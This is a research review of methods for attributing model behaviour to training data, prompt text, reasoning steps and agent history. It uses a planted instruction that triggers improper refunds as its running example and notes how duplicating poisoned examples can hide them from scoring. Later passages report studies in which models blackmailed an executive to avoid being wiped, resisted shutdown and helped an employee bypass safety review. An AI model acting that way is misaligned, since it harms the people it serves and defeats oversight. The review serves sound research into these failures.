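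Neural networks add further errors. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, but *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) explains that a local minimum is enough. The formula then predicts how that minimum will move. The Hessian is also far too big to compute. For the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, it would have more than 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers use compressed approximations.

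An example that the model fits perfectly gets an influence score of 0 under common loss functions, because its gradient is zero. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) give a case in which removing a training point close to the test point leaves the fitted curve unchanged. They argue that leave-one-out removes only the information that a point doesn't share with its neighbours. They also show that, for squared error, the influence function implicitly replaces each example's label with the model's prediction, so this form of removal is also a replacement. Their alternative starts from uninformative labels, gradually restores the real ones and adds up each example's effect along the way.

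### What duplicates do to the scores

In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) calculated the exact effect of redundancy in a simplified dataset of several patterns, each represented by m interchangeable examples. A model learns a pattern from any one of its examples and incurs a penalty of ρ for each pattern it misses.

If m, the number of examples covering each pattern, is 2 or more, removing any one example leaves its pattern covered. Every example in the dataset therefore has a leave-one-out value of 0, even though a model trained on none of them would miss every pattern.

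Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, applies the Shapley value to training examples. It averages an example's contribution over every order in which the examples could be added. If m examples show the same pattern, each contributes ρ when it is the first of them to be added and nothing otherwise. Each comes first in 1/m of the orders, so its value is ρ/m.

Suppose ρ is 1 and someone plants a training example that teaches our customer-support agent to pay a refund whenever a message contains a certain phrase. The table shows each copy's score. The Banzhaf value gives every combination of the other examples equal weight. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) analyses it in a similar model.

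| Copies of the planted example | Leave-one-out | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf | Removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1/100 | 1/2⁹⁹ | 1 |

Adding a single duplicate lowers the leave-one-out value from 1 to 0 for both copies. Each copy's Data Shapley value falls more gradually, and the values still add up to 1. An attacker who repeated the planted example 100 times would still push each copy far down a ranking by either score. An auditor who grouped identical examples and added up their scores would recover the full effect from Data Shapley, but would get 0 from leave-one-out.

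If the agent needed all 100 copies to learn the behaviour, Data Shapley would still give each copy a score of 1/100, but leave-one-out would give each a score of 1.

The dilution depends on the pattern's value staying fixed. Brajovic and colleagues show that if each pattern is as common in the test data as in the training data, larger groups are worth proportionally more, so every example gets the same Shapley value.

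Pruning images with low Banzhaf scores from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, worked better than random removal until about half of the data was gone. After that, pruning with scores estimated from 10,000 models did much worse than random removal, while pruning with scores from 1,000 models stayed slightly ahead of it. Using more models should have made the scores more accurate, but images in large groups of similar examples get low Banzhaf scores, so pruning eventually removes every member of a group.

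Real examples are rarely interchangeable, and Bai and Zhi do not claim that any real dataset exactly meets their assumptions. Their broader point, that an example's value depends on what else is in the dataset, does not require exact duplicates.

### Telling an effect from a different seed

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because a random number called the seed determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the data. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models on many random subsets of their training data, using several seeds for each subset. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, changing the seed produced 3.43 times as much variance in the output as changing the subset. The ratio was 0.19 for matching questions to answers and 0.39 for predicting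 text.

Those experiments changed whole subsets of the data, and removing one example would usually have a much smaller effect. If a developer removes one example, retrains once and gets a different answer, the random seed may well have caused the change. Ley and colleagues therefore define leave-one-out as the difference between two averages over training runs, with and without the example. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), a stable estimate for a single example may require an extremely large number of runs.

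Noise in retraining also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. Researchers often test a method by predicting the outputs of models trained on different subsets and correlating the predictions with the real outputs. Vary and colleagues show that

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where λ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance and R is the number of runs averaged for each subset. With λ = 3.43, a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one run per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This let them reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs.

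Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose defining the effect of a training example as the change its removal causes in the whole distribution of models that training could produce. A developer can measure how much the average output moves, how much the output's variance changes, or how far apart the distributions with and without the example are overall. In a small regression task, these measures picked out different examples. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run, so a test based on averages would have ranked the neighbour too low.

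They also reconsider earlier findings that attribution methods cannot predict leave-one-out results, and conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". For a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between predicted and actual results was close to 0 for individual runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

Ley and colleagues are less optimistic, arguing that removing one example out of billions is unlikely to have any statistically significant effect, so scores for single examples may be ill-defined. To protect privacy, some training methods deliberately limit how much a model depends on any one person's data. The concrete experiment shows that a tiny effect can be real and predictable, but it used a small dataset. For a large language model, the effect may be well defined but take far too much computation to measure.

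Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, tested removal directly on a language model. They took 1,024 passages from Wikipedia and chose 50 of them at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 once on all the passages and once for each of the 50 with only that passage left out, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed had the same initial parameters and data order.

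They then compared the predicted and measured effects of the 50 removals on each of 487 test passages. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted order was exactly right. The average was 0.3966 for their own method, a compressed influence function, and 0.3648 for an earlier method. Noise that remained after averaging over 50 seeds may explain some of the shortfall, but correlations this low are still weak grounds for concluding that a particular training passage was responsible.

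An average over seeds describes what training on certain data tends to produce, but the released model came from one run. An example could raise the chance of a bad behaviour across runs and still have made no difference in that one. Retraining without the example from the original seed gets closer to showing whether it affected the released model, provided the company kept the seed and everything else about the run.

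### Why individual scores do not add up to a group's effect

Removing a group of examples at once avoids some of these problems, because a larger change is easier to distinguish from noise and the group can include all the duplicates. But retraining without every possible group is impossible, so researchers usually estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' influence scores. Heo and colleagues point out that this additivity comes from the approximation, not the real effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

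Suppose a parameter starts at its best value, and the test loss is the square of its distance from that value. If removing either of two training examples moves the parameter by 1 in the same direction, removing one raises the loss by 1, but removing both moves the parameter by 2 and raises the loss by 4. If the two removals moved the parameter in opposite directions, removing both would leave the loss unchanged. The ordinary influence function predicts no effect in any of these cases, because the slope of the loss is zero at the starting point.

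Heo and colleagues add a term for the curvature of the outcome:

I(S) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u

Here u is the sum of H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ) over the examples in the group, and H_f is the Hessian of f. The second term contains a contribution from every pair of examples. In classification tasks, a pair's contribution is generally positive when the examples are similar and have the same label, so removing both does more damage than their separate scores add up to. It is generally negative when the examples are similar but have different labels.

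The new formula was tested by retraining models without groups of similar examples. The tests used six dataset–model pairs, covering image classification on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and numerical prediction on concrete and Parkinson's disease data. The models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. In all six pairs, the new formula's predictions had the highest rank correlation with the real effects, up to 0.67 above that of the ordinary influence function. On the harder pairs, the ordinary influence function's correlation was close to 0.

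A second experiment used the scores to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Each method chose 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of seven tasks. Models trained on the examples with the highest individual influence scores averaged 57.31 across the tasks, worse than the 63.00 for models trained on random examples. Adding the pairwise term raised the average to 66.85. Choosing by individual score alone probably did worse than random because high-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, which fills the training set with near-duplicates.

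The pairwise term does not solve the problem of the 100 planted copies. If the model fits them perfectly, their gradients are zero, so u and both terms of the formula are also zero. An auditor would have to find the copies another way and retrain without all of them.

Removing a large group of passages also shortens training, because a model trained on less data for the same number of passes takes fewer steps. Li and colleagues removed the passages that their method ranked as most helpful for a given test passage and retrained on the rest of a corpus of 232,585 passages. Removing 128 passages raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.87, and removing 25% of the corpus raised it by 13.11. The shorter training accounts for part of the larger increase, so a fair comparison would remove an equally large group chosen in another way.

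### Tracing a bad behaviour to its training data

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it give harmful answers about others, which is called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked which examples were responsible. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions designed to elicit harmful answers. Another model graded ten answers to each question, and about 45% counted as misaligned.

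Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence on the misaligned answers, removed a fifth of the data and retrained. They repeated each test with 12 combinations of initial parameters and data order.

| Examples removed before retraining | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

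Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference, so shorter training does not explain the results. The most harmful-looking examples also did not have the most effect, since removing the 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate.

The least influential examples were also bad advice, and a model trained only on them still became misaligned. The last row of the table shows only that including them lowered the rate compared with training on the more influential examples alone. As in Bai and Zhi's simplified dataset, an example's effect depended on which other examples were in the training data.

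The data were also highly redundant. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. But the choice of examples mattered, since one selection of 5% led to a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another to only 20%.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports similar results for other datasets. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait after retraining, and training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture of good and bad data. The removal experiment tests whether a group of examples is necessary for the full effect, and the training experiment tests whether it is sufficient for a strong one. Paulo and colleagues also cite Xiao and Aranguri (2026), who found filtering effective at reducing misalignment in post-training data of the kind used for production models.

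The retraining experiments provide good evidence about groups of examples. Under this training procedure, including the 1,180 most influential examples raised the misalignment rate by about 5 percentage points on average, and the random removals show that the amount of data did not cause the increase. However, a small fraction of the 1,180 could have been responsible for the whole difference. The other 4,720 examples were enough to produce a misalignment rate of 40% by themselves.

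Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples by score into ten groups and trained a separate model on each. Groups with higher scores generally produced more misalignment, so the ranking is informative throughout its range, not just at the extremes. Each group still contained about 590 examples, and the full dataset is so redundant that removing any one example would probably have no measurable effect. To show that a particular example contributes, a developer would have to compare many small training sets with and without it, which would measure its average effect across those sets.

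The rankings also depend on the model. When Paulo and colleagues used scores from one model to filter another model's data, the scores still helped, but less than the second model's own scores did. A developer who finds the most harmful examples for one model cannot assume that removing them will work as well for its successor.

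## Editing prompts, history and reasoning steps

Removing text from a prompt takes far less compute than removing it from the training data, because it doesn't require retraining the model. The method also works on text the model wrote, such as its reasoning or the record of its earlier actions. But deleting one sentence can change how the model interprets the others, and if the model continues writing after the deletion, it can reintroduce the deleted idea.

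### Masking the context at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set out to find which sentences in a model's context led it to make a particular statement. These can differ from the sentences that support the statement, since a model may misread its source. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random set of them, giving each source a 50% chance of staying.
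3. Calculate how likely the model would be to give its original response to what remains.
4. Repeat with other random sets, and fit a linear equation to the results.

The equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where p is the probability of the original response, vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is the source's score. Because most statements depend on only a few sources, the fitting procedure (LASSO) pushes small weights to zero. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences. When someone had planted a malicious instruction in the context, the method ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

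A linear equation assumes that effects add up, but the effects of redundant sources don't. Suppose the left side of the equation rises by G when our customer-support agent has what it needs to issue the refund. With many random deletions, and ignoring the push towards zero, the planted instruction and the mistaken note each get a weight of G/2 in both the OR case and the AND case. Like Shapley values, the weights therefore don't distinguish the two cases.

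The weights shrink quickly as the number of redundant sources grows. If any one of m sources is enough, deleting one matters only when the random draw has also deleted all the others, which happens with probability 1/2^(m−1). Each source therefore gets a weight of G/2^(m−1), the same dilution as in the Banzhaf values of duplicated training examples. If a planted message has five sentences, each of which would persuade the agent alone, each sentence gets G/16. There is also a 36% chance that none of 32 random deletions removes all five, in which case the results show no effect from the message. An auditor can avoid this by treating the whole message as one source, but only after noticing that the sentences belong together.

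The weights also apply to only one response, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out, so each new response needs a new set of deletions. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues score one statement within a response, they keep everything the model wrote before it, so the score measures a direct effect rather than a total one. If the agent first writes that the policy allows a refund and then announces the refund, deleting the policy note may barely affect the announcement because the earlier sentence remains.

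### Resampling a sentence of the reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. To find out which sentences matter, an investigator can stop the model after each one and force it to answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Thought Anchors* and found that calculations seemed to matter most. But a calculation may only carry out a plan the model wrote earlier, and forcing an answer right after the plan stops the model before it can follow that plan.

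They therefore measured the importance of a sentence S in another way:

1. Keep everything before S, and have the model continue from there 100 times, writing a new sentence T in place of S and then finishing its reasoning.
2. Discard the runs in which T means much the same as S. A separate model scores the similarity, and T counts as different if its score is below the median for all pairs of sentences in the dataset.
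3. Run the model another 100 times with S in place.
4. Compare the final answers from the two sets of runs.

The comparison uses KL divergence, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for network ablations:

importance(S) = KL[ p(answer | S replaced by a different T) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

For example, suppose the model answers "19" in 90% of runs and "20" in 10% when S stays, but "19" in 30% and "20" in 70% when a different sentence replaces S. The importance of S is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03.

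The replacement is always something the model could have written at that point, so the rest of the reasoning follows naturally. But if the model nearly always writes S there, few runs remain after the second step, which is the usual drawback of resampling.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences per solution. Sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or backtracked influenced the answer more than those in which it recalled facts or calculated.

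In one problem, the model had to calculate how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after this sentence does not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

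They also estimated direct effects by blocking later text from attending to a given sentence. These estimates agreed only loosely with the resampling results. The average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling measures total effects. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle overdetermination, such as when a model could reach the same conclusion by either of two routes.

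### When the deleted idea comes back

If a researcher replaces a plan in sentence 13 and the model proposes it again in sentence 15, the replacement will have little effect on the answer, however important the plan is. Similarly, backup heads take over when a researcher ablates a name mover head. To address this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resample repeatedly. After replacing a sentence, they look for its closest match in the new text. If the match is similar enough to the original, they resample from there, repeating this until the idea no longer returns. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only runs in which nothing similar appears at that point or later.

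They tested this on a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company will wipe it at 5pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Every kind of sentence seemed about equally important when they removed each sentence once, but plans such as emailing the executive a threat stood out as more important when they kept the removed content from reappearing.

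Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", usually disappeared after one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points in a choice between two about equally likely outcomes. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the blackmail, but they call this a null finding and not definitive.

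Deleting "My primary goal is survival" gives even less evidence about whether the threat of being wiped mattered, because the emails about the wipe remain in the prompt and may be enough to produce the same behaviour. To test the threat itself, an investigator would have to edit the emails.

The high score for plans also calls for some caution, because the second measure selects runs by what the model wrote later. A run that never returns to the idea of threatening the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever made the model drop the idea, so requiring the plan to stay out can overstate its role. The original measure avoids this problem because it selects only on the replacement sentence, which the model draws from the same starting point every time. However, it removes the plan only once, which can understate the plan's role.

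Handwritten edits can also understate effects. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or copied from other models changed the blackmail rate very little, while sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the text right after them 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. When an inserted sentence changes nothing, the model may have ignored it because it did not fit.

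Part of a prompt can also affect a model's answer after it has been deleted. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint, and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices in the reasoning. If an auditor deletes a planted instruction but keeps the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, much of the instruction's effect may remain.

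### Four ways to edit an agent's history

An agent's history can contain hundreds of messages, tool results and earlier decisions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in that history should change it and run the agent onward from the same point. They name four kinds of edit:

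- **Healed history:** repair the errors in the record.
- **Provenance swap:** keep a piece of text identical but attribute it to a different source.
- **Placebo:** replace part of the history with inert or idealised text of the same length.
- **Counterfactual injection:** insert an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

Correcting an error in an agent's history does not undo changes the error has already made to the world. If the agent has paid a refund and an investigator deletes the payment from its history, the money is still gone. When the agent next checks the account, it will find a mismatch with its history that no normal run would produce. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that such an edit measures only the direct effect of what the agent is shown. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to go back to before the error or repair the world as well. They cite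 an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each began with a correctly repaired repository, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, carried out a provenance swap. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the tasks on which the model failed to correct it. They then asked the model to check its work. In some runs they also presented the same claim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim. The most effective label in each of the ten raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

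Choosing the best of several labels after 30 tasks per combination probably exaggerates the gains somewhat, although nine of the ten results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. A bigger concern is that the edit repeated the claim as well as changing a label. The original claim stayed in the reasoning, and the second copy stood out.

Chen and colleagues ran controls for both. Repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning raised the correction rate by only 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They also tested different wrappers around the second copy, using the model Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic:

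| How the false claim appeared again | Explicit corrections |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 16.7% |
| In plain brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| In a tag with no role | 40.0% |
| As system memory | 70.0% |

Setting the claim apart from other text accounts for about 23 of the 53 points, and the memory label accounts for the other 30. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, and relabelling had no significant effect on their final answers. The experiment shows that the source label affects whether a model points out an error, which is useful to a human reviewer, but it doesn't show that the label makes the model more accurate.

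The same researchers also injected errors into tasks that the models had solved correctly. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim in its final answer 83.3% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% when it came from outside its reasoning. Without any injection, it gave the same wrong answer 3.3% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to treat its memory as true without checking, the model adopted the claim from memory 70% of the time. The memory entry and the instruction to trust it jointly caused most of those errors.

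The best-known result for the placebo edit comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*. They had language models play repeated games in which players do better in the long run by cooperating, and found that showing the models more of the history often made them cooperate less. To test whether the models were reacting to the length of the prompt or to the betrayals recorded in it, the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. In a game about trust, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time with its real history and, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 97.4% of the time with the invented one. Cooperation recovered less in weaker models.

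Length alone does not explain the breakdown. But the edit both removed the betrayals and added 78 invented rounds that gave the model reason to trust the other player. When Llama-3.3-70B could see only the last two rounds of a game, with no invented ones, it cooperated 50.8% of the time. The invented rounds therefore probably did more than cancel the effect of the betrayals. Replacing the 78 rounds with neutral text of the same length would give a better estimate of how much the betrayals contributed.

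Developers also use history edits to improve agents. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) hold a run fixed up to one decision, edit only the text visible to the model, and compare several samples of its next action with and without the edit. This avoids rerunning the whole task, but a better next action does not guarantee a better outcome. One round of changes based partly on such tests raised scores on three benchmarks by 3.1 to 4.4 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-5.6-Luna, scores changed by between −1.8 and about +1 point.

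### Changing one element of a scenario

Researchers use the same kind of edit to explain why a model misbehaves in a test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system that samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each one and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

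In one case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight. The investigation traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold", because removing the line changed the behaviour. A developer who saw only the original transcript might have concluded that the model was generally willing to undermine oversight. The edit shows that the line made a difference in this scenario, but not which of the three adjectives was responsible or whether another line encouraging confidence would have had the same effect.

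The evidence is stronger in a more ordinary example, in which Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function. It made the error in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The investigator also tried "upper" and "lower", which caused the error, and "multiplier" and "offset", which suppressed it. Because two pairs of names produced each result, these tests are better evidence than a single edit would be that the model relied on names suggesting a range.

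Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to judge which experiments changed several variables at once, and excluded those from their evaluation data. They also excluded unstable behaviour, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording. They then tested whether three tools for reading a model's internal activity helped another AI predict the results of the edits, and found that none did. The tools' output usually described both the edited concept and the behaviour, but one tool's output described the concept as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had worked.

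Shutdown tests show how much the interpretation of an edit can matter. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials, giving them a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several models sometimes subverted the mechanism to finish the task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that this behaviour vanished in Gemini 2.5 Pro when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. From this and the model's reasoning, the researchers concluded that it had been trying to complete what it took to be its main goal.

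The result did not hold for every model. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* compared increasingly forceful instructions, ending with one that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

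Even for Gemini, the edit doesn't show why the model resisted. The added sentence resolved an ambiguity, but it also gave the model a strong new order, which even a model with a weak tendency to keep itself running might obey. A better test would change what the shutdown would prevent. If the model stopped resisting once it was told that another system would finish the task, that would be evidence that it had resisted to get the task done rather than to keep itself running.

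An edit can also change whether the model believes it is in a test. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 40% of runs when it takes the situation to be real and in 10% when it suspects a test. If the original prompt leads it to suspect a test in 20% of runs, it will resist in 34% overall. If an emphatic instruction about shutdown raises that share to 80%, resistance will fall to 16%, even if the instruction has no other effect. The developer would credit the clearer instruction with an 18-point improvement that might disappear in real use.

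Counting how often the model's reasoning mentions a test would reveal some of this, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Developers can also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, in both versions of the prompt, and check whether the edit still has an effect. It is simpler to make the same edit in several scenarios that differ in how realistic they look. If the effect is about the same size in all of them, a change in suspicion is less likely to explain it.

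## Rerunning an agent after changing one step

The edits so far changed what a model reads. An investigator can also change something an agent did, such as its decision to pay a refund, and let it continue from there. This resembles ablating a component partway through a forward pass. But the later layers of a network apply fixed arithmetic, so the same ablation should give the same result each time. An agent makes its later decisions again in each rerun, and chance affects each one, so two reruns can end differently even with the same change or with no change.

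### Five interventions

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, treats a run as a sequence

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ is the result the tool returned, and y scores the outcome, here 1 for an improper refund and 0 for none. Before each action, the agent is in a state sₖ, made up of its system prompt, its list of tools and every message so far. The model assigns probabilities to the possible actions in that state, and the agent draws one. As described earlier, the investigator can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, swap the model, or resample, which means having the agent draw its action again in the same state. The agent then continues on its own. Repeating the continuation many times gives the share of runs that end in a refund, with a confidence interval.

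Shah calls resampling the null intervention because it changes only the random draw. It measures how much the outcome depended on the agent's choice, given what the agent had read. It cannot measure the effect of the planted instruction, which stays in the agent's state. If the instruction makes the agent issue the refund every time, resampling any step still ends in a refund, and every step scores 0. To measure the instruction's effect, the investigator would have to edit the history.

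### The point of commitment

Suppose the agent looks up the order, decides whether to refund it, and then issues the payment. After reading the planted instruction, it decides to pay 60% of the time, and once it has decided to pay, it always does. Resampling the decision produces a refund in 60% of reruns, 40 percentage points below the factual run. Resampling the lookup has the same effect, even if the lookup had no bearing on the decision, because the agent also makes the decision again. Resampling the payment has no effect.

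The size of an effect therefore cannot show which step mattered. Shah instead uses the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect's confidence interval excludes zero. In this example, it selects the decision. Until then, a different draw could still have saved the run. Shah considers it a category error to blame the payment, which only carried out the agent's earlier decision.

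The step that the rule selects can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent fails to follow through on its decision 5% of the time. Out of 20 reruns from the payment step, about one would end without a refund. The interval for the effect would almost always include zero, so the rule would select the decision. Out of 1,000 reruns, about 50 would end without a refund, and the rule would select the payment. An investigator could avoid this by setting the smallest effect that counts before doing any reruns.

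### Dividing a failure between two steps

When two steps cause a failure only together, resampling them one at a time cannot divide the responsibility between them. Shah estimates Shapley values for these cases. The value of a set of steps S, written v(S), is the share of runs that end badly when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent resamples all the others.

Shah tested the estimator on a simulated three-step run that ends badly only if two specific steps both go wrong. The exact total to divide among the steps was 0.91, which implies that each of the two goes wrong 30% of the time. If the agent resamples both, the run ends badly 9% of the time. Keeping one recorded mistake raises this to 30%, and keeping both raises it to 100%. Keeping a step's mistake therefore adds 0.21 if the agent still resamples the other step and 0.70 if the other mistake is already kept, for an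 average of 0.455. The estimator returned 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one.

Resampling each step separately and adding the effects would overstate the total, because resampling from the earlier step also resamples the later one. The effect is 0.91 when both steps are resampled and 0.70 when only the later one is.

The values add up to 0.91 rather than 1 because 9% of reruns fail even when the agent makes every choice again. If an agent fails on every rerun, there is nothing to divide among its steps, so they all get 0.

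Shah validated the point-of-commitment rule and the Shapley estimator only on synthetic models with a known structure, and used mock tools in the demonstrations. The tests are good evidence that the calculations are correct, but they provide little evidence of how well the method would diagnose a real agent.

### Three effects of the same step

Mahale uses a chain of four steps to show how much the treatment of later steps matters. Each step's action is a 0 or a 1:

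- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1, a retrieval, is also a coin flip.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies the retrieval with probability q = 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is y = w × a₁ + (1 − w) × a₃. With w = 0.5, the retrieval and the tool call count equally. The tool call copies the retrieval if u₃, a random number between 0 and 1, is below 0.9. In the factual run, the four actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, u₃ was 0.770, and the outcome was 1.

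Mahale defines three effects of resampling step k. In each case, the investigator averages the outcome over many redraws of that step and subtracts the factual outcome:

- **Total effect under fresh noise:** every later step decides again with new random draws.
- **Total effect under the original noise:** every later step decides again, but with the random draws it had in the factual run.
- **Direct effect:** every later step keeps its factual action.

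A negative number means that the outcome would have been lower on average.

| Step | Total effect, fresh noise | Total effect, original noise | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, the retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, the tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Under fresh noise, step 0 ties with the retrieval. Rerunning from step 0 repeats the retrieval's coin flip, so the average outcome falls to 0.5, just as it does when the investigator reruns from the retrieval itself. Mahale proves that the two are equal on every run of this chain, so more reruns would not separate them. Step 2 ties with the tool call for the same reason.

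When the rerun reuses the original noise, the retrieval and the tool call repeat their original values unless they depend on what was changed. Neither depends on step 0, so changing it has an effect of exactly 0. Changing the retrieval to 0 makes the tool call copy the 0, and the outcome falls from 1 to 0. Since the redraw changes the retrieval half the time, the average effect is −0.50.

The direct effect is measured with the tool call held at 1, so changing the retrieval to 0 lowers the outcome only to 0.5. The average direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 of the retrieval's total effect passes through the tool call.

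That direct effect depends on an unusual continuation, because if the retrieval had been 0, the tool call would have been 1 only one time in ten. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how likely the agent would have been to take the later actions that the investigator holds fixed. This probability should be averaged only over the reruns in which the resampled action changed, because averaging over all reruns gives 1/2 in this chain for any value of q.

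### A decisive step can score zero

A step can affect the outcome even when its total effect under the original noise is 0. On about one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value from the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval was 1 and the tool call was 0, which gives an outcome of 0.5. If we change the retrieval to 0 and keep the noise, the tool call becomes 1 and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is 0 because its effect through the tool call cancels its direct effect of −0.25.

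The effect under fresh noise is also 0 on these runs, because the factual outcome already equals the average outcome of a rerun. The two routes cancel exactly only when they have equal weight, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the retrieval's total effect on such a run would still be only −0.1, a third of its direct effect of −0.3.

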